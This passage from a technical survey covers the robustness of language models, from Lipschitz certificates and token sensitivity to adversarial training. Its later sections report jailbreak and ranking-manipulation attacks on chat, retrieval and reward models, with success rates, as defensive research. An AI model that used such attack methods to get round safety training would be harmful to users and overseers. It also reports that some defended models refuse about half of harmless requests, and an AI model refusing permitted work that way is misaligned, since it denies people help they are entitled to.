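Newhouse and colleagues tested robustness on images by comparing two small classifiers that both had about 45% accuracy but had bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. As attacks changed the pixels more, the classifier with the lower bound lost accuracy more slowly. This fits the expectation that models with lower bounds are more robust, but the networks had no attention and their inputs were not tokens.

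### From a constant to a certified radius

As in the earlier sigmoid example, dividing a margin by a Lipschitz constant gives a certified radius, a distance within which the label can't change. With several logits, the margin m is the highest logit minus the second highest.

Suppose the input moves by r, so that the vector of logits moves by at most Lr in Euclidean length. If two of the logits change by a and b, the gap between them changes by |a − b|, which is at most √2 · √(a² + b²), and so at most √2 · Lr. The worst case is a = −b, when one logit falls and the other rises by the same amount. The prediction is therefore safe for every r below

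r = m / (√2 · L)

Luo and colleagues trace this formula to 2018 work on image classifiers. The certified radius is proportional to the margin divided by the constant. Multiplying all the logits by 10 doesn't change the radius, because the margin and the constant both grow tenfold.

Newhouse and colleagues' bound limits the RMS change of the logits. The Euclidean change is √v times as large for a vocabulary of v tokens, so the radius for their models becomes m / (√(2v) · L). With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, √(2v) is about 317.

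If the top token is ten times as likely as the next, m = ln 10 ≈ 2.3, and the radius for the model with a bound of 10 is 2.3 / 3,170, or about 0.0007. This model's embeddings have an RMS size of 1. If its tokens are spaced like those of the larger models described earlier, a token's nearest neighbour is typically 1.0 to 1.2 away, and the certificate covers less than a thousandth of that distance. Without the factor √v, the radius would still be only 0.16, at most about a sixth of the distance.

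For the model that matches the baseline, the radius is about 7 × 10⁻²⁶⁷. Near 1, 64-bit floating-point numbers are about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so a change as small as this radius would be lost in rounding.

Better bounds would help, but any global constant can certify only a limited radius. Suppose a sentiment classifier prefers "positive" by a margin m for "The film was good." and "negative" by the same margin for "The film was bad." If the embeddings of "good" and "bad" are a distance D apart, the margin changes by 2m between them, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 2m/D. Dividing m by this constant gives a certified radius of at most D/2. The constant therefore cannot certify the harmless swap of "good" for "fine" unless "fine" is less than half as far from "good" as "bad" is. Synonyms are usually not that close, because embeddings are nearly all about equally far apart.

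### Transformers that are Lipschitz by construction

Instead of capping the weights of a nearly standard transformer, one can choose layers that cannot enlarge a change. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, build such layers from steps of gradient descent. Their feed-forward layer is

x − τWᵀ ReLU(Wx + b)

with the step size τ between 0 and 2/‖W‖². In one dimension with b = 0 and W = w > 0, the layer's slope is 1 for negative x and 1 − τw² for positive x. The limit on τ keeps τw² between 0 and 2, so the slope stays between −1 and 1.

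Their attention layer subtracts a multiple η of the attention output from x. In one dimension, with a fixed context, its slope is 1 − η · Var, where Var is the variance of the transformed context tokens under the attention weights. The same kind of variance makes ordinary attention arbitrarily steep, but here the minus sign and a small enough η keep the slope between −1 and 1. This requires the layer to use the same matrix to compare tokens and to produce the vectors it passes on, and the permitted η depends on how large the layer's inputs can be.

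For any fixed context of any length, a network of these layers has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 with respect to the query, the vector being updated. Furuya and colleagues also prove that, as long as the inputs stay in a bounded region, such networks can approximate every function with a single output that has this property and a bounded Lipschitz constant with respect to the context.

For text, the constant with respect to the context matters at least as much, since replacing a word changes the context for the other positions. The theory guarantees that this constant is finite, but it depends on the input region and the number of layers, and it could be too large to certify anything. The approximation theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training on text would find them in a network of practical size.

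Researchers also limit Lipschitz constants to help models learn and to keep training stable. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) reports that an optimizer designed around a Lipschitz constraint helped language models learn "impossible languages", artificial languages with rules unlike those of human ones. Newhouse and colleagues found that their 145-million-parameter model trained stably without normalization when they capped its weights, but failed when they didn't. They also point to the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2, whose optimizer limits the query and key weights to keep attention scores from growing too large. Limiting those weights controls only one part of the network, so it doesn't bound the Lipschitz constant of the whole.

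No one has yet shown that a large language model can combine competitive accuracy with a global bound small enough to certify a useful radius. Newhouse and colleagues don't know whether their training would stay stable at larger scales, and their bound rises quickly with depth unless the cap is 1. They suggest that progress may require a different architecture or an approach that doesn't rely on a global constant.

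## What does smoothness mean when the smallest change is a whole token?

A text cannot be changed by an arbitrarily small amount, but one can try every single-token edit and count how many change the output. This count is the discrete counterpart of steepness in a continuous function.

### Distances on text

The Hamming distance between two sequences of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ. "The film was good." and "The film was bad." are at Hamming distance 1. The edit distance, also called the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another, so it also applies to sequences of different lengths. "The film was not good." is one insertion away from "The film was good.", but comparing them position by position gives three differences, because the insertion shifts everything after it.

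The unit matters too. Turning "good" into "bad" takes one token edit but three character edits.

Neither distance reflects meaning, and no single distance could do so for every task. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity*, give the example of "I am happy" and "I am sad". Replacing "happy" with "sad" reverses the right answer if the task is to classify sentiment, but does not change it if the task is to identify sentence structure.

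### Counting the edits that change the output

Most of the theory concerns strings of bits, where each position allows only one substitution. The sensitivity of a function f at an input x is the number of positions at which flipping the bit changes f(x). An input with sensitivity 0 is robust at Hamming distance 1. The average sensitivity of f is its mean sensitivity over all 2ⁿ inputs of length n. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes sensitivity as a discrete counterpart of smoothness.

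The Lipschitz constant cannot distinguish between non-constant functions that map bit strings to 0 or 1, because it is exactly 1 in Hamming distance for all of them. If such a function gives different outputs for two inputs, then changing one input into the other bit by bit must flip the output at some step. To tell these functions apart, we have to count how many single-bit changes flip the output.

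Three functions of three bits show the range. Parity depends on whether the number of ones is even, majority depends on whether there are more ones than zeros, and the third function returns the first bit.

| Input | Parity | Majority | First bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 111 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Each of the other six | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |

The majority function on three bits outputs 1 at 110. Flipping the first bit gives 010 and flipping the second gives 100, which both change the output to 0. Flipping the third gives 111, which leaves the output at 1, so the sensitivity at 110 is 2. The sensitivity is 0 at 000 and 111 and 2 at the other six inputs, so the average is (2 · 0 + 6 · 2)/8 = 1.5.

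The differences in average sensitivity widen as the input grows. With 101 bits, the average is 101 for parity, about 8 for majority and still 1 for the first bit. Majority's average grows roughly as 0.8√n. At 101 bits, it comes entirely from the about 16% of inputs that are as close to a tie as possible, which have sensitivity 51. All the others have sensitivity 0.

### Why transformers struggle with sensitive functions

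If attention spreads its weights over n tokens, changing one token changes the result by only about 1/n. Attention can concentrate on one token, which is enough to read the first bit. But parity depends on every token, so some other part of the network has to amplify a change of size 1/n enough to flip the output. Normalization can do this because its slope can be very large.

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) proved that this solution is fragile. As inputs get longer, a transformer that computes parity needs larger weights or more amplification by its normalization layers. Large amplification requires a standard deviation very near zero, and almost any small change to the model's parameters moves the standard deviation away from zero. Both the amplification and the sensitivity then collapse.

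They measure this fragility by adding a random vector of length ρ to the parameters and taking the mean squared change in the output. If the outputs are ±1 and the model's vectors are long compared with its number of layers, this quantity, called sharpness, is at least about

(average sensitivity) / n

for very long inputs, however small ρ is. For parity the ratio is 1. That is the squared change when an output of 1 or −1 drops to 0, halfway between the two answers. For majority the ratio is about 0.8/√n, which tends to zero, so the theorem gives no obstacle. Training looks for parameters at which the loss is lowest, and a transformer that computes parity sits at a minimum with extremely steep walls. Gradient descent tends to settle in flatter ones.

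Experiments agree with the prediction at lengths far from the theoretical limit. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. Sharpness rose steadily with length when the task was parity. It was orders of magnitude lower, and hardly rose, when the task was to compute the majority, the first bit or the mean of the bits. When they trained on the parity of 25 bits, the loss suddenly fell to zero just as the sharpness jumped.

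Parity becomes easy if the model may write down intermediate results. It can output the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. Each new value depends only on the previous value and the next bit. With this method, the sharpness stayed low even at lengths of around 300.

The theorem applies to encoders, in which every position can attend to the entire input. Hahn and Rofin leave open whether the same limits hold for decoders, which most current language models are. The theorem also describes the shape of the loss, which is not quite the same as predicting what training will do.

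### A preference for low sensitivity

Transformers lean towards insensitive functions even before training. When Bhattamishra and colleagues sampled random weights for transformers and LSTMs, the transformers tended to compute less sensitive functions. They then trained both on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels until the networks had memorised every label. Random labels have no pattern that could favour one way of treating unseen strings over another, but the transformers again ended up with much lower sensitivity.

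Hahn and Rofin connected this preference to sharpness. They drew random functions of 10 bits, which have an average sensitivity of about 5 because flipping any one bit changes the output half the time. They trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs and used them to label the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the original ones, and training on fewer examples lowered the sensitivity further. New transformers trained on all 1,024 inputs reached flatter minima for the completed functions than for the original ones.

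Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* that the preference for insensitive functions does not merely reflect how common those functions are. In a random function of n bits, any given input has sensitivity 0 with probability 2⁻ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ inputs, so the expected number with sensitivity 0 is one, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. They proved that for a transformer with random parameters, the chance of at least one such input is 1 once inputs are long enough.

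Their result is stronger than the one based on averages, but such theorems can be far from practice. The first-bit function has sensitivity 1 at every input, so the theorem also rules it out for long enough inputs. Yet transformers learn it reliably at the moderate lengths that Kövér and colleagues tested.

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) tests seven theories of what transformers can do against the behaviour of trained models. Sensitivity theory applies to nine of the tasks and correctly predicted the results of small transformers on six. On the other three, which include adding binary numbers, the transformers failed to learn a task that the theory does not rule out. For five pretrained language models, tested without intermediate reasoning, the theory was right on only two of seven tasks. These models failed on majority as well as parity.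 High sensitivity is therefore a good predictor of difficulty, but tasks with low sensitivity can also be hard.

### One "not" should change the answer

A series of single edits can turn any text into any other, so a classifier with sensitivity 0 at every text would give every text the same label and be useless. Some single edits should reverse the predicted sentiment, such as inserting "not" into "The film was good." or replacing "good" with "bad".

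Language contains small parity problems. "It is not true that the film was not good" has two negations, and deleting either one reverses the meaning. The label depends on the parity of a few tokens among many that don't matter. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers learned a similar function, the parity of 4 bits hidden among 40, while LSTMs generalised poorly on it. Transformers were also almost perfect on a range of functions that depend on only a few bits, even with 10% of the training labels wrong.

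A preference for low sensitivity thus helps to the extent that the task has low sensitivity, as Hahn and Rofin also stress. A language model should change its answer when, and only when, the meaning changes. Counting flips doesn't separate those that follow a change in meaning from those that don't, and the count is less well defined when each position has many possible substitutions instead of one.

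### Knowledge continuity

Sun and colleagues avoid choosing a distance on text by measuring distance inside the model. For two examples, they take the distance dₖ between the vectors that the model computes at its k-th layer. They also compare the model's losses, which measure how wrong its answers are, instead of comparing the answers. The volatility of an example x with label y at layer k is

σₖ(x, y) = E[ |loss(x, y) − loss(x′, y′)| / dₖ(x, x′) ]

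where the average E runs over other examples (x′, y′) from the data. If two reviews are 0.5 apart at that layer and have losses of 0.1 and 2.1, the ratio is 4. A model is ε-knowledge continuous at layer k if the average volatility over the data is below ε.

Because volatility is based on the loss, it barely penalizes a classifier for correctly changing its label when "not" is added. A classifier that labels both "The film was good." and "The film was not good." correctly has a low loss on each, so the pair adds almost nothing to the volatility, however close their vectors are. Volatility is high when the model is right about one text and wrong about another that it represents in nearly the same way.

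The guarantee comes from Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity with mean ε exceeds t with probability at most ε/t. Here the quantity is the difference in loss between two random examples divided by the distance between them. If the examples are less than δ apart and their losses differ by more than η, this ratio exceeds η/δ, so the probability of drawing such a pair is at most εδ/η. With ε = 0.1, δ = 1 and η = 0.5, the bound is 20%.

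We would like to know what share of the *nearby* pairs are bad. If a share p of all pairs is nearby, the argument bounds the bad share among them by εδ/(ηp). This bound is 40% when half of all pairs are nearby, but 200% when a tenth are, which rules nothing out. Sun and colleagues state a theorem of this conditional kind for examples near a chosen set, but the bound in their simplest version is εδ/η, without p in the denominator. That looks too strong when few examples are nearby, because a few bad neighbours hardly affect an average over all the data.

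The guarantee also applies to typical data, while an attacker looks for atypical texts. It limits the effect of shifting the model's internal vectors by a distance δ, but not how far changing a word shifts those vectors, so it does not certify that the model is robust to edits.

Knowledge continuity only modestly predicts how often real attacks succeed. Sun and colleagues used TextFooler, a method that replaces words with near-synonyms, to attack a range of language models that classify film reviews. The models' average volatility explained 35% of the variation in the attack's success rate (R² = 0.35). Adding the models' size and family raised this to 48%.

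Volatility works better as a training penalty. Adding the volatility of a randomly chosen layer to the loss raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 47.9% to 75.1%, and its accuracy on unaltered reviews from 93.6% to 94.8%. The random choice favoured layers whose volatility best predicted TextFooler's success, so this test is biased in the method's favour, but accuracy under a second attack also rose from 45.2% to 84.9%. On ANLI, a set of inference questions that people wrote to mislead models, the gains for GPT-2 were only 1.3 to 4.4 percentage points.

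### Six ways to damage a text

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how language models respond when their tokens change. They altered 300 passages from Wikipedia articles in six ways and gave the original and altered versions to four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. They recorded the loss per token, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each next token. The smallest GPT-2 had a loss of 3.92 on the original passages. They also recorded output divergence, which is the edit distance between the outputs for the original and altered text, divided by the length of the longer output.

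| Change | Loss at 5% | Loss at 30% | Divergence at 5% | Divergence at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 6.10 | 7.21 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Keyboard typos | 5.91 | 7.19 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Random tokens | 4.81 | 8.57 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Random words | 4.67 | 7.38 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Synonyms | 4.21 | 5.43 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled tokens | 4.37 | 6.02 | 0.11 | 0.39 |

At a 5% rate, typos changed the output almost three times as much as random tokens did, partly because the typo rate is per character and the other is per token. If each character has a 5% chance of changing, a five-letter word stays intact with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%, so nearly a quarter of such words contain an error. A 5% token rate alters only one token in twenty.

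The loss is also hard to interpret. Chan and colleagues compute it on the altered text itself, so it includes the loss on random tokens, which should be high for a good model. This may be why random tokens at a rate of 30% raised the loss of the Qwen2.5 models by 0.86 more than that of the GPT-2 models, even though the Qwen2.5 models had a lower loss on the original text. The two families also divide text into tokens differently, which makes their losses per token hard to compare. The loss doesn't always rise with the amount of damage, either. With random characters, it fell from 7.21 at a rate of 30% to 6.73 at 50%, while divergence kept rising. Synonyms are the best test of unwanted sensitivity in the table because they come closest to preserving the meaning, and replacing 5% of the words with synonyms still gave a divergence of 0.13.

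Chan and colleagues also compared random substitutions with a gradient-based attack. At each randomly chosen position, the attack uses a linear estimate from the gradient to shortlist the 50 tokens expected to raise the loss most, tries them all, and keeps the one that raises it most. For each successful substitution, the control put a random token in the same position.

| Model | Loss at 5%, gradient | Loss at 5%, random | Loss at 30%, gradient | Loss at 30%, random |
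|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.38 | 4.81 | 11.03 | 8.52 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.89 | 4.29 | 10.34 | 8.29 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.81 | 4.22 | 10.09 | 8.87 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.48 | 3.92 | 9.80 | 8.61 |

The attack did more damage than random tokens in all six models at both rates. In the smallest GPT-2, it raised the loss about 1.6 times as much as random tokens did at 5%, and 1.5 times as much at 30%. The gap in output divergence was smaller, with 0.64 for the attack and 0.57 for random tokens at 30%. Most of the attack's strength seems to come from trying the shortlisted candidates. When the shortlist contained only the token ranked first by the gradient, the loss at 30% was 8.91, not far above the 8.52 for random tokens.

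### One typo, several tokens

Typos do more damage than the number of changed characters suggests because tokenizers store frequent strings as single tokens. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* uses a toy vocabulary with the 26 letters and the pieces "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution", so the word "revolution" is one token. If someone types "revolutipn" instead, neither "revolution" nor "ution" matches, and the shortest possible division is "re", "v", "ol", "u", "t", "i", "p", "n". This one-character edit replaces one token with eight and moves every later token seven positions along. The same thing happens with a real vocabulary, but the damage is usually smaller because there are more pieces to match.

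The tokens can also change while the text stays the same. For example, the sequence "re", "v", "ol", "ution" also spells "revolution". A tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, called the canonical split, and standard training uses only that split. Other splits are a clean test of robustness because the characters are identical, so nothing could justify a different answer.

Steger, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters on questions about the letters in words. It answered 94.0% correctly with canonical tokens. Accuracy fell to 64.2% when they picked a division into tokens at random from all the possible ones, and to 6.1% when they searched for the most harmful division.

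Those figures come from a small model on a spelling task, where the way text is split into tokens matters more than usual. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, given ten solved examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning, lost 13.6 points on the same task. On six ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, it lost between 1.9 and 7.4 points.

Training can remove much of the weakness. When the researchers randomly split tokens during fine-tuning, making half as many splits as there were tokens, the loss in accuracy shrank from 29.8 points to 0.5, and accuracy with canonical tokens was 94.8%. Their best method kept accuracy at 69.6% against the worst division the search could find. Using random divisions in the prompt's examples, without fine-tuning, helped much less.

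### Typos, paraphrases and prompts in larger models

Larger models lose less accuracy to typos, at least on simple tasks. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on altered French text, including Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters. Keyboard typos were the most harmful change and lowered accuracy by 0.89 to 4.02 percentage points at the higher of two intensities. Within each family, the larger models lost less accuracy, but the quality of their probabilities was no more robust. A model can therefore keep its answer while its confidence becomes less reliable, and a test that checks only labels would miss this.

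Typos reduce performance more on tasks with several steps. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested typo rates as high as 70%. The accuracy of Qwen models on school mathematics problems in several languages fell from about 40% to about 27%, while performance on classification fell less.

Average accuracy can hide most of the instability caused by paraphrasing. If rewording turns 10 answers in 100 from right to wrong and another 10 from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though a fifth of the answers changed. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in 13 models on factual and mathematical questions. Accuracy usually changed only a little between wordings, but in the worst case a model got more than 23% of questions right in one wording and wrong in another. Models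 often answered correctly in at least one wording, so they had the knowledge but did not use it consistently. In some models, average accuracy also falls. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports drops of 6 to 10 points on school science questions for two models with 7 billion parameters.

Results conflict on whether the format of the prompt matters. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gave eight models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test with no special prompt, with an expert persona and with a fixed answer format. No model's score differed significantly between these conditions. Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. Scores this high also limit instability, because a model that is wrong on 2% of questions under each of two prompts can change between right and wrong on at most 4%.

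*Confidently Wrong* (2026) found the opposite with GPT-5.4 on five legal classification tasks. With a standard prompt containing solved examples, GPT-5.4's accuracy was between 36.4% and 66.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored above 87% on all five tasks. On one task, where about half of the correct answers were "yes", GPT-5.4 answered "yes" 98.7% of the time with the standard prompt and 45.5% of the time with a simpler prompt without examples. A strong model can be stable across the prompts in one test and still fail badly with a particular format in another.

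Seemingly harmless changes to a text can cause errors by pushing a model's scores in a consistent direction. Suppose a sentiment classifier scores a review at 0.5, where anything above 0 means "positive", and typos lower the score by 0.8 on average with a spread of 0.3. The classifier then labels most misspelled copies "negative", and their average score is also negative. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, observed such shifts in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters after typos, invisible characters and changes of format.

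They bound how far an output moves by the sum of two terms, one for the average shift and one for the random spread around it. Only the second contains the Lipschitz constant, so they conclude that a small constant doesn't ensure robustness on its own. A small enough constant would also limit the average shift, because an output can't move further than the constant times the size of the input change. But no one can prove a constant that small for a capable language model, so in practice one has to measure the average shift.

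Once we measure the shift, we can subtract it from the score. In the example, adding 0.8 back would restore the right label for most misspelled copies. This works if typos move all reviews in the same direction. If typos lower the scores of positive reviews and raise those of negative ones, no single correction helps both. Zhou and colleagues found tasks of each kind.

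## Does training against embedding perturbations protect against changed tokens?

Adversarial training trains a model on the most damaging inputs near each training example. For language models, finding these inputs takes much less computation in embedding space than among real texts. Models trained on embedding perturbations resist changed tokens better than models trained without them, but the protection is uneven and weakest against texts far from the training examples.

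### A maximum inside a minimum

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training replaces each example's loss with the worst loss in its neighbourhood:

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ T(x)} loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

E averages over training examples x with correct answers y, and T(x) is the set of permitted changes δ. In embedding space, T(x) usually contains every change that moves each token's embedding by at most ε. Training alternates between an inner step, which looks for the δ that gives the highest loss with the weights fixed, and an outer step, which adjusts the weights to reduce the loss at that δ.

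The simplest inner step sets δ = ε · g/‖g‖, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings. In the earlier example, the logit of "positive" had the gradient (0.3, 0.4) at the embedding of "good". If "positive" is correct, the most damaging step goes in the opposite direction. With ε = 0.1, this step is (−0.06, −0.08) and lowers the logit by about 0.05. A more thorough search takes several smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and pulls δ back whenever its length exceeds ε.

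Searching for perturbations in embedding space takes much less computation than searching over tokens. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every coordinate of every token's embedding, whereas a token search has to run the model on many candidate texts. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, count 20 passes through the model for a ten-step search in embedding space. R2D2, an earlier method that trains on optimised token sequences, needs 2,570 passes per search, about 128 times as many.

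### From accuracy to defence

The first uses of embedding perturbations in training text models had little to do with attacks. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) perturbed the word embeddings of an LSTM to train a classifier that generalised better. They ruled out defence as a purpose, because a perturbed embedding matches no word and an attacker who supplies text presumably can't reach the embeddings. One variant, which needs no labels, trains the model to give the same output before and after the perturbation. It reduced the error rate on film reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%. The embeddings had to be normalised, because training could otherwise have made them so long that a perturbation of length ε had little effect.

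Random noise helped less than adversarial perturbations because a random step is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. The average review in the data has 239 words, each represented by 256 coordinates, so the step's component along the gradient is typically 1/247 of the step's length.

Later work brought the method to pretrained transformers. *FreeLB* (2019) also does not address security, and it reports better results on language-understanding benchmarks. *SMART* (2019) reports similar gains from an adversarial penalty that makes the model smoother around its training inputs.

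Other methods target word substitutions. They replace the ball with the convex hull of the embeddings of a word's synonyms, which is the set of all their weighted averages. If each of 20 words has 10 candidates, there are 10²⁰ possible texts, but 200 weights describe any point in the hulls, and the inner step can adjust those weights by gradient. Every permitted text is a corner of this region, so the worst point in the region is at least as damaging as the worst permitted text. The inner step may miss that point, so training alone doesn't guarantee robustness to these substitutions. These methods also depend on a list of synonyms and don't cover insertions or deletions.

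### Is a small ball enough?

The same reasoning would apply to a ball that contained the embeddings of other tokens. The balls Xhonneux and colleagues use are too small for that, with a radius of 0.05 to 0.1 times the average embedding length. If their models' tokens are spaced like those measured earlier, the nearest token is typically 1.0 to 1.2 average embedding lengths away, so the radius is 4% to 10% of that distance.

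A much larger ball of perturbations could include words with opposite meanings. In Miyato and colleagues' baseline model, "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good". Training a sentiment classifier to give the same answer throughout a ball that contains both words would teach it to ignore the difference between them.

Attacks that work in embedding space also may not work in text. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that adversarial embeddings usually lose their effect when the nearest real tokens replace them.

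There is still reason to expect some protection, because the inner step moves the embedding exactly in the most damaging direction, and a token swap can't. Suppose embeddings have length r and 4,096 coordinates, and their directions are unrelated to the gradient. A swap may move the embedding by 1.4r, but by the calculation used earlier for noise, even the most damaging of 130,000 tokens moves it only about 0.07r along the gradient. A perturbation of length 0.07r along the gradient does as much harm, and Xhonneux and colleagues used radii in that range. This estimate assumes the model's output is linear, which it is not over a distance of 1.4r, so the calculation makes transfer plausible but doesn't establish it.

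### Counting the edits

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tests whether training against embedding perturbations protects three models that score texts against changed tokens. A retriever finds passages for a query, a reranker puts them in order, and a reward model rates a chatbot's answers. The attacks edit an irrelevant passage or a bad answer until it outranks the right one. The table gives the average number of edit steps the attacks needed, counting each failed attack as 512 steps.

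| Model and type of edit | Ordinary training | Embedding perturbations | Training on the same type of edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever, token swaps | 16.2 | 17.4 | 18.4 |
| Reranker, token swaps | 61.8 | 76.2 | 178 |
| Reward model, token swaps | 93.8 | 123 | 258 |
| Retriever, simple character and word edits | 62.7 | 80.2 | 161 |
| Reranker, simple character and word edits | 122 | 168 | 270 |
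| Reward model, simple character and word edits | 97.9 | 148 | 256 |

Training against embedding perturbations made every attack harder, raising the number of steps needed by 7% to 51%. Training on the text edits themselves raised it by 14% to 188%, but that comparison favours the second method because the attacks used the same type of edit as its training. A third attack, in which a language model proposes plausible replacement words, is a fairer test because none of the models had trained on it. Embedding training helped there too, but less than the text-based methods in five of six comparisons.

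Embedding training did little against insertions, because moving token embeddings within a ball never adds a token. Adding an irrelevant sentence to a relevant passage raised the retriever's score in 31.2% of cases after ordinary training and in 28.2% after embedding training. Training on inserted text reduced this to 10.2%. As in older work, embedding training improved accuracy on unaltered text. The retriever's average benchmark score rose from 57.0 to 58.1 and the reranker's from 61.5 to 62.2.

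### Teaching chatbots to refuse

Xhonneux and colleagues trained five chat models with 2 to 7 billion parameters against embedding perturbations. The inner step of the training searches for the perturbation that makes a harmful answer most likely. The outer step updates the model to make a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely under that perturbation. The training data also includes ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

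They tested the models on 40 harmful requests, using attacks that append optimised tokens or rewrite the request. One rewriting attack succeeded on 10% of requests against their version of Zephyr 7B and 40% against the version trained with R2D2. It still often succeeded against Mistral 7B and Phi-3-mini. Phi-3-mini resisted all the attacks in the main comparison when trained with a second objective, based on preferences between answers. Fine-tuning Gemma with this objective but without perturbations did not make it more robust, so the perturbations were essential.

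Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under a token search. The p-value of 0.0075 implies that they computed this correlation from only four models, all versions of Gemma, so it is weak evidence that one kind of attack can stand in for the other.

### Combining text and embeddings

*MIXAT* (2025) compares embedding training with several alternatives on a broader set of attacks. One alternative, latent adversarial training, perturbs the vectors in the model's hidden layers instead of its input embeddings. One version of it preserves ordinary behaviour by fitting the model to normal answers, and the other by keeping its outputs close to the original model's. Another alternative trains on persuasive rewordings of harmful requests. The paper's mixed method, also called MIXAT, rewords a request and then perturbs the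 embeddings of the result, so the model trains on x′ + δ, where x′ is the reworded text and δ is the perturbation.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded against Zephyr 7B, again on 40 harmful requests, and how many harmless requests from a separate set the model still answered.

| What training changes | Token search | Rewording | Any of seven attacks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
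| Nothing (original model) | 85.0% | 87.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Tokens (R2D2) | 0% | 65.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Embeddings | 5.0% | 40.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Hidden layers, fitted to normal answers | 20.0% | 30.0% | 52.5% | 38.4% |
| Hidden layers, kept close to the original | 45.0% | 62.5% | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| Wording | 55.0% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Wording or embeddings | 10.0% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
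| Wording and embeddings together | 12.5% | 0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |

Training against embedding perturbations protected well against the token search but poorly against rewording, while training on rewordings did the reverse. Training against changed tokens generalized no better than training against embedding perturbations. Some of the protection comes from a general tendency to refuse, since the model trained against embedding perturbations refused about half of the harmless requests.

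Mixed training included the kind of rewording in the table, but the resulting model also resisted two rewriting attacks that were not used in training. Neither attack succeeded on any request, whereas both succeeded on 42.5% against the model trained on embeddings alone. The advantage was similar in the much larger Qwen2.5-32B, where at least one attack succeeded on 7.5% of requests after mixed training, compared with 82.5% after embedding training. Training Zephyr with the mixed method cost about $11, compared with $20 for embedding training and $192 for R2D2. It cost less than embedding training mainly because it needed fewer steps.

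All these methods usually failed in a harder test. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, used a diffusion language model to generate varied natural prompts that would plausibly lead to a given harmful answer. Against Llama 3 8B, these prompts succeeded for 88% of requests after embedding training, 94% after latent training and 77% after mixed training. The mixed-training model resisted every other attack in the study at least 96% of the time.

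Hu and colleagues then trained on generated prompts of this kind and also perturbed their embeddings, which reduced the success rate to 32%. Training without the perturbations reduced it further, to 23%, but left the model more vulnerable to other changes. Random alterations to a request's text succeeded for 88% of requests without the perturbations and for none with them. The token search succeeded for 20% without them and 8% with them. Embedding perturbations therefore seem to protect the model against inputs close to each training prompt, including many texts with altered tokens, but they don't make up for prompts that are missing from the training data.

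Another way to improve embedding training is to give more weight to examples whose loss stays high under perturbation. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) did this in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* and reduced the average success rate of four attacks on Mistral 7B from 10.0% to 5.6%. Those four did not include the rewriting attacks that embedding training had resisted least in the comparison on Zephyr.

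### A theory for linear transformers

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a mathematical explanation for the transfer. They study a one-layer transformer without softmax that solves regression problems. Each prompt contains N examples of a linear rule y = w · x, and the model has to apply the rule to a new x. An attacker may move the last M examples by up to ρ each. Training instead perturbs the embedded examples Wx by up to ε, where W is the embedding matrix. For a simplified version of this training, they prove that the expected error under attack is at most

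O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

The singular values σᵢ are the factors by which W stretches its principal directions. The bound on the damage from input changes has the embedding-space radius ε in its denominator, so increasing ε lowers the bound.

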